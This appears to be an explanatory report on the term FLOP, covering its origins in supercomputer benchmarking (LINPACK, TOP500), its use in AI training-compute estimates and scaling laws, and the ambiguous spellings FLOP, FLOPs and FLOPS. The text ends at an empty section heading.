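# The term "FLOP" in AI: its history, its spellings and its meanings

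## Where the word came from and how it came to rate supercomputers

FLOP is short for floating-point operation, one step of arithmetic on numbers that a computer stores in a form like scientific notation. Engineers and mathematicians began using the word in the 1970s to rate fast computers and compare methods of calculation. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) later adopted it to measure how much computation goes into making a model, and lawmakers adopted it from them. The word can now mean either an amount of arithmetic or a speed of arithmetic, and the spelling does not reliably show which. The least ambiguous practice is to write FLOP for the amount, both singular and plural, and FLOP/s for the speed. This report follows that practice from here on, except when discussing someone else's usage.

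### Numbers, totals and rates

A chemist writes 6.02 × 10^23 instead of a 24-digit number. The 6.02 gives the significant digits, and the exponent, 23, gives the position of the decimal point. A floating-point number has the same two parts, plus a sign, written in base two with a fixed number of bits. The usual 64-bit format keeps about 16 decimal digits. Because the exponent can shift ("float") the point, the format can hold the mass of an electron or a galaxy equally well.

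Arithmetic on such numbers takes several small steps. To add 1.5 × 10^3 and 2.5 × 10^1, the hardware first rewrites the second number as 0.025 × 10^3, then adds the digits to get 1.525 × 10^3, then rounds if the result has too many digits to store. Together these steps count as one floating-point operation, as does a single subtraction, multiplication or division, so working out a × b + c takes two. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices (square tables of numbers) by the schoolbook method takes about 2n^3 operations, because each of the n^2 entries in the result needs n multiplications and n − 1 additions. Doubling n therefore makes the job about eight times as large.

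A count such as 2n^3 is a total, like a distance, while operations per second is a rate, like a speed. The job determines the total, but the rate also depends on the machine. A computer that performs 2 × 10^12 operations per second finishes a job of 7.2 × 10^15 operations in an hour, and a machine half as fast takes two hours.

Both quantities take metric prefixes: mega for a million (10^6), giga for a billion (10^9), tera for 10^12, peta for 10^15 and exa for 10^18. Larger prefixes exist, but people who discuss the totals for large AI models mostly write the exponent, as in 10^25 or 10^26. Each step in the exponent is a factor of ten. A machine running continuously at one exaflop/s, a speed that only a handful of rated supercomputers reach, would need 10^8 seconds, or about three years and two months, to perform 10^26 operations.

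### Megaflops as a measure of speed

The term first appeared in print as a rate. In October 1974 David Kuck, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, argued for it in *Computer System Capacity Fundamentals*, a technical note from the US National Bureau of Standards. People had traditionally measured computer speed in mips, millions of instructions per second. Kuck objected that an instruction could be simple indexing on one machine and a whole inner product of two vectors on another. As designs diverged, mops (millions of operations per second) became the more reasonable measure. But in numerical work, floating-point arithmetic is the reason for having the computer, and shifts and logical operations are overhead. So "megaflops", millions of floating-point operations per second, might be the most relevant measure.

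Kuck took much of this back on the next page, calling the figure "quite irrelevant for most computations performed in the real world every day". Database work and file processing involve almost no floating-point arithmetic, so the speed of memory and of input and output matters more. Most of the note tries to develop a better measure, "capacity", which combines the speed of the processor with the speed of the memory that feeds it. In one of Kuck's examples, the memory can move data twice as fast as the processor can handle it. If a program needs four units of memory traffic for every unit of processing, the memory saturates first and the processor runs at half its full rate, whatever its advertised megaflops. The same problem appears on a much larger scale in the supercomputer results of 2026.

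T. Keller's December 1976 evaluation of the Cray-1 supercomputer for Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory used "MFLOPS" to mean a million floating-point operations per second. The Oxford English Dictionary's earliest citation is a 1977 paper by D. A. Calahan on vector processors, three years after Kuck's note. Calahan also explained how to calculate the rate by dividing the number of operations by the computing time. The number of operations comes from the mathematics of the algorithm, so nobody has to count them as the machine runs.

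Popular accounts often credit Frank McMahon of the Livermore laboratory in California with coining the word. They may be right, but no document from the time appears to support them. Kuck introduces the word without attributing it to anyone. The foreword to the National Bureau of Standards note lists Sidney Fernbach of Livermore among the people at the February 1974 discussion from which the note grew, so the word could have reached Kuck from Livermore, but this is only conjecture.

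### A flop as a unit of work

Numerical analysts, meanwhile, needed a name for a unit of work so they could compare methods rather than machines. Cleve Moler and Charles Van Loan used "flop" this way in their 1978 paper *Nineteen Dubious Ways to Compute the Exponential of a Matrix*. Their flop was larger than the modern one. In the 1981 guide to MATLAB, a program for matrix calculations, Moler defined it as one execution of a Fortran statement such as S = S + X(I)*Y(I). That covers a multiplication, an addition, finding the I-th entries of X and Y, and fetching and storing the numbers. The unit suited matrix calculations because most of their arithmetic comes in statements of this form, and it made some allowance for the time spent moving data.

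Gene Golub and Van Loan spread the definition through their textbook *Matrix Computations*, then changed it in the 1989 second edition, where a flop became a single addition or multiplication. The same Fortran statement now contained two flops instead of one, and multiplying two n-by-n matrices took 2n^3 flops instead of n^3. The newer definition soon became standard, but a count from before 1989 can be half the size of a later count for the same work.

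### How the LINPACK benchmark produces its number

The rate became famous through the LINPACK benchmark, which nobody had planned as a contest. LINPACK was a library of Fortran subroutines for solving systems of linear equations. Dongarra, Luszczek and Petitet (2002), in *The LINPACK Benchmark*, call the benchmark "in some sense, an accident". It began as an appendix to the library's 1979 manual, with times for 23 computers solving a system of 100 equations, so that users could estimate how long their own problems would take. The work grows with the cube of the number of equations, so someone with 1,000 equations could multiply the listed time by 1,000.

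Moler, one of the library's developers, tells the story in MathWorks' *The LINPACK Benchmark*. The developers asked about two dozen universities and laboratories to try the software and time two of its subroutines. Almost half of the machines needed a second or more. Yale's DEC-10 did not have enough memory for 100 equations, so the developers used 75 and extrapolated. Jack Dongarra then calculated each machine's rate in megaflops and wrote it by hand on the table of timings. He kept collecting results for decades, "more as a hobby than anything else", according to the 2002 paper.

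The test itself goes like this. A program fills an n-by-n matrix with random numbers and chooses the right-hand sides of the equations so that every unknown should come out as 1. The first timed subroutine then performs Gaussian elimination, the method that many people learn at school. It subtracts multiples of the first equation from all those below to remove the first unknown, does the same with the second equation, and so on down. Removing the k-th unknown changes (n − k)^2 entries of the matrix, at a cost of one multiplication and one subtraction each. Over all the columns that comes to about n^3/3 multiplications and as many subtractions, or (2/3)n^3 operations. The second subroutine works back through the simplified equations to find the unknowns, which takes about 2n^2 more. Finally the program checks that the answer satisfies the original equations to within rounding error, and reports

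rate = ((2/3)n^3 + 2n^2) / time in seconds.

Dongarra printed a sample run in Netlib's *Frequently Asked Questions on the Linpack Benchmark and Top500*, a document on an online archive of mathematical software. With n = 100 the formula gives 666,667 + 20,000 = 686,667 operations. The elimination took 0.001540 seconds and the second step 0.000069, together 0.001609. Dividing one by the other gives about 427 million operations per second, and the printout has 426.8 megaflop/s. (The accompanying text puts the second step at n^2 operations, but the printed rate comes out only with 2n^2.)

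The figure of 686,667 comes from a formula, not from a count of what the processor did. Dongarra and colleagues did count the operations in the elimination step at n = 100, and found 328,350 additions, 333,300 multiplications and 99 reciprocals. The total, 661,749, is less than one per cent below the formula's 666,667 for that step. The subroutine also made some 10,000 comparisons and took 5,364 absolute values, which the formula leaves out.

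The original test allowed no changes to the program, not even to the comments. A later version has 1,000 equations and lets people substitute their own solver. The version that now ranks supercomputers also lets them choose the number of equations, and its usual software is called HPL, for High-Performance LINPACK. In every version, the credited operation count for n equations is (2/3)n^3 + 2n^2, whatever method the owner uses, so for a given n the rating depends only on the running time. IBM's Blue Gene/L, which led the ranking in 2005, solved 1,769,471 equations at 280,600 gigaflop/s. The formula gives about 3.7 × 10^18 operations for that run, so it must have taken roughly three hours and forty minutes.

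To protect the convention, the LINPACK organisers forbid a method of multiplying matrices that the mathematician Volker Strassen found in 1969. It uses fewer operations than the schoolbook method. If each matrix is cut into four blocks, the schoolbook method needs eight multiplications of blocks, while Strassen's needs seven and some extra additions. Repeating this on ever smaller blocks reduces the total from the order of n^3 to about n^2.81. Large LINPACK runs spend most of their time multiplying blocks of matrices, so the method could shorten them. A machine that used one level of it would skip up to an eighth of the multiplications and still receive credit for them, which could raise its rating by as much as 14 per cent with no change in the hardware. According to Netlib, the method "will distort the true execution rate", and its numerical error can be 10 to 100 times greater. The distortion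 is the more important objection, because the rating is meant to describe the computer rather than the algorithm.

The rules also require 64-bit arithmetic. Computers process and move shorter numbers faster, so without this rule an owner could gain speed by giving up accuracy. (AI developers make that trade on purpose and do most of their arithmetic with 16 bits or fewer.) The accuracy check enforces the 64-bit rule, because an answer computed only with shorter numbers will normally fail.

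### Peak rates and measured rates

Manufacturers often quote another figure, the peak rate, which is calculated without running a test. It is the number of additions and multiplications that a chip can complete in one clock cycle, multiplied by the number of cycles per second. An Intel Itanium 2 at 1.5 gigahertz could complete four per cycle, so its peak rate was 6 gigaflop/s. Netlib compares the peak rate to a "speed of light" for the machine because the manufacturer guarantees that no program will exceed it.

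Programs usually run well below a machine's peak speed. In Dongarra and colleagues' comparison using the 100-equation test, a Pentium III reached 138 megaflop/s out of a peak of 750, or 18 per cent, and the NEC SX-5, a supercomputer processor, reached 856 out of 8,000. The gap is mostly due to the time it takes to move data to and from memory. For each pair of operations, one multiplication and one addition, the old LINPACK code has to fetch a number from memory and put one back, and the arithmetic units sit idle during these transfers. Newer programs such as HPL split the matrix into blocks, hold a block in the fast memory close to the processor, and use each number many times while it is there. If the blocks are large enough, arithmetic once again limits the speed.

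Software alone can therefore change the figure a lot. Netlib's table lists the Cray-1 at 3.4 megaflop/s in 1979 and 12 in 1983, with the same single processor and clock speed, probably because compilers improved. Moler's figure for a Cray-1 in 1977 is higher still, at 14. Neither source explains the difference, though Moler mentions that the rules allowed people to customise the lowest-level routines.

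### The TOP500

Hans Meuer, who ran a supercomputer seminar in Mannheim, had been publishing counts of vector computers by manufacturer since 1986. By the early 1990s a machine's manufacturer indicated little about its power, and in June 1993 a ranking by LINPACK result, the TOP500, replaced the counts. It has come out twice a year since. The table shows some of the machines that have held the record, with figures from Netlib and, for 2026, from the list's organisers.

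| Year | Machine | Measured rate (LINPACK) | Peak rate | Measured as share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Fujitsu NWT | 124.5 gigaflop/s | 236 gigaflop/s | 53% |
| 1997 | Intel ASCI Red | 1.338 teraflop/s | 1.830 teraflop/s | 73% |
| 2002 | NEC Earth Simulator | 35.61 teraflop/s | 40.83 teraflop/s | 87% |
| 2005 | IBM Blue Gene/L | 280.6 teraflop/s | 367.0 teraflop/s | 76% |
| 2026 | LineShine | 2.198 exaflop/s | 2.736 exaflop/s | 80% |

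LineShine, at the national supercomputing centre in Shenzhen, entered the TOP500 list at number one in June 2026 (TOP500, *LineShine Debuts at No. 1*) and stayed there in the November edition. It is the first machine in China to lead the list since 2017, according to TOP500 (2026). The next four are El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora in the United States and JUPITER Booster in Germany. These five are the only machines on the list that reach an exaflop/s.

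LineShine reached 80 per cent of its peak in large part because LINPACK's matrices are dense, meaning that almost every entry is nonzero, and dense matrices suit the trick of reusing blocks to reduce the memory problem. Moler pointed out in 2013 that most large matrices in practice are sparse, or mostly zeros, and that memory access now usually takes longer than arithmetic. When LINPACK began, multiplication was slow, and a LINPACK result was a fair guide to how other technical programs would run. Moler thought this was no longer true, but saw nothing that could soon replace LINPACK as the way to name the world's fastest computer.

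Dongarra shared the worry, and with Mike Heroux he devised a companion test, the High-Performance Conjugate Gradient (HPCG) benchmark. It solves a sparse system by successive approximation. In each round the machine rereads the whole matrix and does only a couple of operations with each number. TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) lists LineShine first in this ranking too, with 22.00 petaflop/s, and El Capitan second, with 17.41 petaflop/s. Both machines run at one per cent of their LINPACK rates.

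El Capitan scores higher than its standard LINPACK rating on HPL-MxP, a variant that lets a machine do most of the work in low-precision numbers and then refine the answer. It reaches 16.7 exaflop/s on this test, according to *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (Открытые системы, 2026). The computer therefore has three official ratings, all in floating-point operations per second, and the highest is about 960 times the lowest.

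Little else had changed in November 2026. The top ten were the same as in June, and only 27 of the 500 systems were new, which TOP500 calls the lowest number ever "by a wide margin". The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* counted 45 new systems a year earlier. According to the Chinese journalist 翁 (2026), in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*, the combined LINPACK rate of all 500 machines still rose by 4.4 per cent in six months, to 19.57 exaflop/s, and a machine now needs 2.857 petaflop/s to get on the list.

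Reporters blame AI for the lack of newcomers. In the headline of *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, Shilov (2026) writes that AI data centres are taking up the new hardware. The organisers have a similar view. In remarks that 翁 takes from the American outlet Network World, they see growth moving to "AI factories", and from machines that work on one very hard problem at a time to machines that serve many jobs at once. This is plausible, since the research group Epoch AI estimates that five American cloud companies held about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

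Still, 27 is the number of computers submitted, not the number bought. A computer appears on the list only if its owner runs LINPACK and sends in the result, and some owners refuse. The Next Platform reports that China's national laboratories and the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois have long declined to take part. A private AI cluster could be faster than LineShine and not appear in the ranking. *The supercomputer race no longer means what it used to* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes running HPL on such clusters as a distraction. The test occupies the whole machine for hours to measure its speed at 64-bit arithmetic, which AI training hardly uses.

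## How AI forecasting and scaling research took up the count

AI researchers first borrowed supercomputer engineers' measure of speed, floating-point operations per second. They wanted to know when computers would match the human brain, and they could try to estimate the speed of both. The total number of operations became important later, when training a model took enough arithmetic to limit what anyone could build.

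### From the brain's speed to a training total

The roboticist Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, estimated the brain's computing power by comparing the human retina with programs that detect edges and motion in images. He judged that the retina does the work of a computer running at 1,000 mips, the older unit that Kuck had criticised. The whole brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, so he put it at 100 million mips, or 10^14 instructions per second. He used chess as a rough check. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, calculated moves like a general-purpose computer of 3 million mips, about 1/30 of his figure for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of about 1/30, but nobody had measured that efficiency, so the match is weak evidence for his estimate.

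In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Bostrom (1998) estimated the brain's processing power from its neurons and synapses (the connections between neurons). The brain has about 10^11 neurons with some 5,000 synapses each, every synapse carries about 100 signals a second, and each signal contains perhaps 5 bits. The product is 2.5 × 10^17, which Bostrom gives as 10^17 operations per second. Bostrom treated this as close to an upper limit, because much of the brain's signalling seems redundant, and took Moravec's 10^14 as the lower figure. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. If speeds doubled every 12 to 18 months, the best machines would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024.

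The hardware forecast held up well. Blue Gene/L had passed 10^14 FLOP/s by 2005, and the five fastest machines on the 2026 list each reach at least ten times 10^17 FLOP/s. This comparison treats Bostrom's operations, which are really bits of signal, as floating-point operations. Human-level AI did not arrive with Blue Gene/L, but Bostrom had written that it would take software as well as hardware.

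By 2020 the usual unit for such estimates was FLOP/s. Joseph Carlsmith compared several methods in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software, and that more than 10^21 FLOP/s was unlikely to be needed.

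Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, was trying to forecast when someone could afford to train a model that would transform the economy. That depends on the total arithmetic needed for training, so Cotra's draft report of 2020 converted the brain's rate into totals. In the simplest case, a brain working at 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10^24 FLOP, which might be the amount needed to learn what an adult knows. Adding up the computation of all the nervous systems in the history of evolution gave about 10^41 FLOP. For the estimates in between, Cotra used the brain's rate to guess how large the model would have to be, then worked out how much data a model of that size would need.

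A range of 17 powers of ten leaves much uncertain. In *Transformative AI and Compute*, Lennart Heim suggests treating such milestones as something like upper bounds. If computers reach them and transformative abilities still have not appeared, the missing pieces are probably algorithms.

### The petaflop/s-day

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez had already begun collecting totals for real systems. In OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), they charted the computation used for 15 well-known results, from the image classifier AlexNet of 2012 to the game-playing programs AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. They argued that the power of the best models was most likely to correlate with the amount of computation used to train a single model, rather than with the speed of one chip or the capacity of the biggest data centre.

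OpenAI's 2018 analysis "AI and Compute" measured training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work done in a day at 10^15 operations per second, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. The analysis compared this unit to the kilowatt-hour, which multiplies a rate of energy use by time to give the total energy used. It counted each addition and each multiplication as one operation, regardless of precision, and tried to estimate the operations actually performed instead of the hardware's peak. It aimed to be correct within a factor of two or three.

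The total number of operations in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. In an addendum, OpenAI extended the data back to 1959 and found that the total had doubled about every two years before 2012.

The 3.4-month doubling time from 2018, equivalent to more than elevenfold growth a year, no longer holds. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, puts growth in training compute for frontier language models at five times a year since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months. The largest training run in Epoch AI's summary of known runs is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 5.8 million petaflop/s-days. That is roughly a billion times AlexNet's total and 500 times Cotra's figure for a human lifetime.

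Most such figures are outsiders' estimates. *Please Report Your Compute*, an opinion piece in *Communications of the ACM*, pointed out that none of the award-winning papers at three leading AI conferences in 2021 stated their training compute unambiguously. It recommended the total number of FLOP as the standard measure.

### Six operations per parameter per token

For language models there is a short formula. A language model is a neural network, which consists mostly of matrices of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers split text into tokens (words or parts of words) and train the model to predict each next token from those before it. If N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, then training compute C is approximately

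C ≈ 6ND.

The 6 is roughly the number of operations needed per parameter to train on one token. In the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, the computer multiplies an input by the parameter and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations. In the backward pass, the computer works out how to change the parameters to improve the prediction. For each layer, it calculates how the error depends on the parameters and how it depends on the layer's inputs. The second result is used to pass the correction back to the previous layer. Each of these calculations takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so together they add four.

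OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 1.75 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^11 = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 3,650 petaflop/s-days. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, lists 3.14 × 10^23 "flops" and 3,640 petaflop/s-days, because it uses the more exact count of 174.6 billion parameters.

The formula, which comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), leaves out the tables that turn tokens into numbers, various small steps within each layer, and part of the attention mechanism, through which the model relates each token to earlier ones. The computation in that part of attention grows with the length of the text the model can consider at once, known as its context. In a model of standard shape, the paper's count implies that it would add about context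 length / (12 × width) to the computation the formula counts, as a fraction of that computation, where width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. GPT-3 has a context of 2,048 tokens and a width of 12,288, so the omission is only 1.4 per cent. With a context of a million tokens at the same width, the omitted part would be almost seven times as large as everything the formula counts. The formula is still used because developers usually do most of their training on much shorter passages.

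Many current models are mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. For these models, N should be the number of parameters active for each token. *ÜberWeb* (2026) applies the formula this way to Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion for each token. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 501.3 billion parameters, 23.4 billion of them active, and 23.8 trillion tokens of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the full parameter count would give 7.2 × 10^25, about 21 times too much.

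### Loss at a given budget

Training compute (C) depends on model size (N) times the amount of training text (D), so a developer with a fixed number of operations can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot. The speed of the computers affects how long the training takes, but not which choice gives the better model. Researchers looking for the best choice therefore used the total number of operations as their variable.

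Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and measured the loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next token. When they chose the model size well for each budget, loss fell in proportion to C^−0.05, so each tenfold increase in computation reduced it by about 11 per cent. They also concluded that most of any extra budget should go to larger models. The best model size N grew as C^0.73 and the best amount of text D only as C^0.27, so with ten times the budget the model should be about 5.4 times larger and the text only 1.9 times longer. They stated their budgets in petaflop/s-days, written "PF-days".

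Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) reached a different answer in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, which gives compute budgets in "FLOPs". They trained more than 400 models. In one experiment they set nine budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP and trained models of many sizes at each, giving smaller models more text to keep total compute the same. At every budget, loss was lowest at an intermediate model size, because smaller models had too few parameters and larger ones had seen too little text. The best model size N grew with the budget C as C^0.49, and the amount of training text D grew as C^0.51.

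They got a similar result by fitting an equation to the losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Here E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for a finite model, and the third is the penalty for finite training. Setting D = C/(6N) and finding the N that minimizes the loss gives N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)), which came to C^0.46. A third method gave an exponent of 0.50 for both model size and data. All three methods suggest that model size and data should grow at about the same rate.

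Hoffmann and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the parameters and should shrink as training nears its end. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every run and measured losses partway through, when the learning rate was still high. These losses were higher than they would have been if the runs had been scheduled to end there, so training on less data looked less effective than it was. Most of Kaplan and colleagues' models were also much smaller than those Hoffmann and colleagues used.

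To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, with the same amount of compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher (280 billion parameters). Chinchilla was trained on over four times as much text and beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, it scored 67.5 per cent, more than seven points above Gopher. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, notes that other groups have also found that parameters and training tokens should grow in roughly equal proportion, though one of them found that better data lowers the best ratio of tokens to parameters.

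Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter became a popular rule of thumb, but it minimises only training compute. A smaller model takes less compute to run, so a developer who expects many users may train one on far more tokens per parameter. The table uses figures from Hoffmann and colleagues, *ÜberWeb* and Reflection AI, and counts only active parameters for Trinity Large and Beam.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | 6ND, in FLOP | Tokens per parameter |
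|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 | 1.1 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 20 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 36 trillion | 8.6 × 10^23 | 9,000 |
| Trinity Large | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10^24 | 1,300 |
| Beam | 23.4 billion | 23.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1,000 |

### Estimating a total from the hardware

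If a developer does not publish N and D, outsiders can work from the machines instead:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak rate of each × utilization × seconds.

The number of operations used to train AlexNet can be estimated from the hardware or by counting them directly. AlexNet's creators reported training it for five to six days on two graphics chips, each with a peak of 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s. OpenAI assumed that the chips averaged 33 per cent of their peak. Over 5.5 days, or 475,200 seconds, that makes 2 × 1.58 × 10^12 × 0.33 × 475,200, or about 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP. Counting the operations gives nearly the same answer. Training made 90 passes through 1.2 million images, and each image took 0.75 billion multiply-adds in the forward pass. Multiplying by two operations per multiply-add, and by three to cover both the forward and backward passes, gives about 4.9 × 10^17 FLOP. The two methods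 agreed less well for Neural Architecture Search, a 2016 project for which OpenAI got 22 petaflop/s-days by counting and 31 from the hardware.

Utilization is usually the uncertain input. Google's 2022 paper on its language model PaLM introduced model FLOPs utilization, a definition that many developers now use. It is the number of tokens a system processes per second, divided by the number it could process if its chips did only the necessary arithmetic at their peak rate. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) gives that maximum as P/(6N + 12LHQT). P is the peak rate, N is the number of parameters, and the second term covers attention, with L layers, H attention heads of size Q and passages of T tokens. If attention is ignored, an Nvidia A100 chip with a peak of 312 teraflop/s could process at most 297 tokens per second when training a model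 the size of GPT-3. A system that processed 120 tokens per second per chip would have a utilization of 40 per cent.

The word "necessary" matters because developers often save memory by discarding results from the forward pass and calculating them again during the backward pass. The definition excludes these repeated operations because they don't train the model any further. As *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) puts it, the measure reflects "effective training progress rather than total executed operations". For PaLM, Google reported 46.2 per cent by this definition and 57.8 per cent with the repeated work included. LINPACK's fixed operation count follows a similar principle.

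Training rarely comes near the 80 per cent of peak that LineShine reaches on LINPACK, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and other chips. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* suggests assuming 30 per cent of peak for large language models when no better figure is available. It also lists reported values from about 25 per cent for GPT-3 to 56.5 per cent for Google's LaMDA.

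For the newest models, outsiders may have to guess every input to a compute estimate. A commenter on the forum post *My picture of the present in AI* estimated the training compute of Anthropic's Claude Mythos by assuming three months of training on the equivalent of 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, at 40 per cent utilization. The result is 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, more than twice the figure for Grok 4. The estimate would halve if the training used 16-bit arithmetic, which runs at about half the speed on these chips. It is a reasonable guess only at the order of magnitude.

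### How well training FLOP tracks capability now

Loss measures how well a model predicts text, and a model with lower loss is not necessarily better at following instructions or solving problems. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied how pretraining compute relates to scores on such tasks, using about 7,000 versions of models. For each amount of compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2 per cent of models would exceed. At 10^24 FLOP, it was 83 per cent on a test of following instructions and 54 per cent on hard mathematics problems. They then estimated these scores from older models and checked them against newer ones. On four of the six tests, the share of newer models above the estimated score stayed within two percentage points of what they expected, but in mathematics newer models kept exceeding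 it.

This is decent evidence that pretraining compute limits what developers can get out of a model, at least for some skills. It is weaker evidence about any particular model, since the curves describe the best results at each budget. An estimate that ignored compute was also only somewhat less accurate, with an average error of 3.6 percentage points on newer models, compared with 2.2 for the compute-based estimate.

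The larger difficulty is that most recent gains no longer come from pretraining. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models used to get about 100 times as much computation in pretraining as in later training. From around September 2024, new methods for training models to reason at length let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. That helps explain how GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks despite probably having less training compute. Similarly, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4's pretraining used more data than any other model's at the time, yet reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller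 rivals.

Reinforcement learning also complicates the count. The model first generates attempts, which needs only forward passes, and then learns from some of them. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) therefore counts 2N operations for each token generated plus 6N for each token used in an update. Leaving this stage out can now seriously understate the total. Reflection AI ran Beam's reinforcement learning on 10,500 Nvidia GB300 chips for four weeks. If each chip has a peak of about 2.5 petaflop/s in 16-bit arithmetic and all of them ran throughout, a utilization of just over 5 per cent would match the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of pretraining.

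Developers can also spend computation after training, by letting a model reason for longer or try a problem many times. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10^24 in a model that uses this extra computation, though these figures are illustrative rather than measured. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes estimating capability from a weighted sum of the logarithms of training compute and of the compute used to run the model, a method it describes as imperfect.

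*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) goes further, arguing that the returns to raw computation diminish so strongly that even companies able to scale up much faster than others will end up with little advantage. Progress at the frontier has not slowed so far. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index of capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. This does not refute the paper's argument, because its model assumes that the training objective stays the same, and the faster progress came with a change in how developers train.

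Deciding which operations belong in the total is also becoming harder. Epoch AI asks, for example, whether a small model's training compute should include the training compute of a large model that wrote its training data. It is similarly unclear whether to count failed experiments, because the usual figure covers only the final run. In early 2026 the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed how much they had spent on computation for research and development as they prepared to sell shares. Epoch AI compared these amounts with the estimated cost of their published models and found, as it had for OpenAI, that final training runs accounted for less than half of the spending.

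## Four spellings, and what is counted as one operation

Writers show whether they mean a total or a rate mainly by how they end the word. "FLOPs", with a small s for the plural, should mean a number of operations, while "FLOPS", with a capital S for "second", should mean operations per second. The two are indistinguishable in speech and in headlines set in capitals, and many writers ignore the distinction.

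Of six general dictionaries published or consulted between 2004 and 2023, five define the term as a rate. The Oxford English Dictionary defines "FLOP" as "a floating-point operation per second", and the Concise Oxford, Collins, American Heritage and Merriam-Webster also give a speed, under "flop", "flops" or both. Only Chambers defines "flop" as "a floating-point operation", the sense AI researchers use when they write that a training run took 10^25 FLOP.

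Engineers usually write "FLOPs" for totals and "FLOPS" or "FLOP/s" for rates, the rule given in *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026), a guide to counting computation. Nvidia follows this rule when it rates a chip at "35 PFLOPS", or 35 petaflop/s. Its competitor AMD breaks it in *Posts by Ben Sander*, a series on AMD's blog, where "Peak FLOPs" is a speed. The analysts at SemiAnalysis also write "FLOPs" for chip speeds.

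The opposite mistake is common too. The documentation of PyTorch, a popular software library for building neural networks, uses the column heading "GFLOPS" for a total, the amount of arithmetic each image classifier needs to process one image. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2025) gives totals in "petaFLOP", a word that many people use for a speed. Supercomputing specialists mostly avoid the problem by writing speeds with a slash. Netlib's *Terms*, a slide of definitions, uses "flops" for operations and "flop/s" for operations per second.

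| Spelling | Meaning | Who writes it this way | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP | Total | AI forecasters and policy researchers | Epoch AI: "floating point operations (FLOP) required to train the final version" |
| FLOPs | Usually a total | Most machine-learning papers | Hoffmann and colleagues' training budgets |
| FLOPs | Sometimes a rate | AMD, SemiAnalysis | Sander: "Peak FLOPs" |
| FLOPS | Usually a rate | Most chipmakers | Nvidia: "35 PFLOPS" |
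| FLOPS | Sometimes a total | Some software documentation | PyTorch: 15.36 "GFLOPS" for the classifier ConvNeXt Base |
| FLOP/s, flop/s | Rate | Supercomputing specialists, AI forecasters | Netlib: "Mflop/s" |
| FLOPs/s | Rate | Lennart Heim in 2021 | *Transformative AI and Compute*: "FLOPs/s per $" |
| petaFLOP | Total of 10^15 operations | Our World in Data | Our World in Data: "total petaFLOP" |

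### The proposal to drop "FLOPs"

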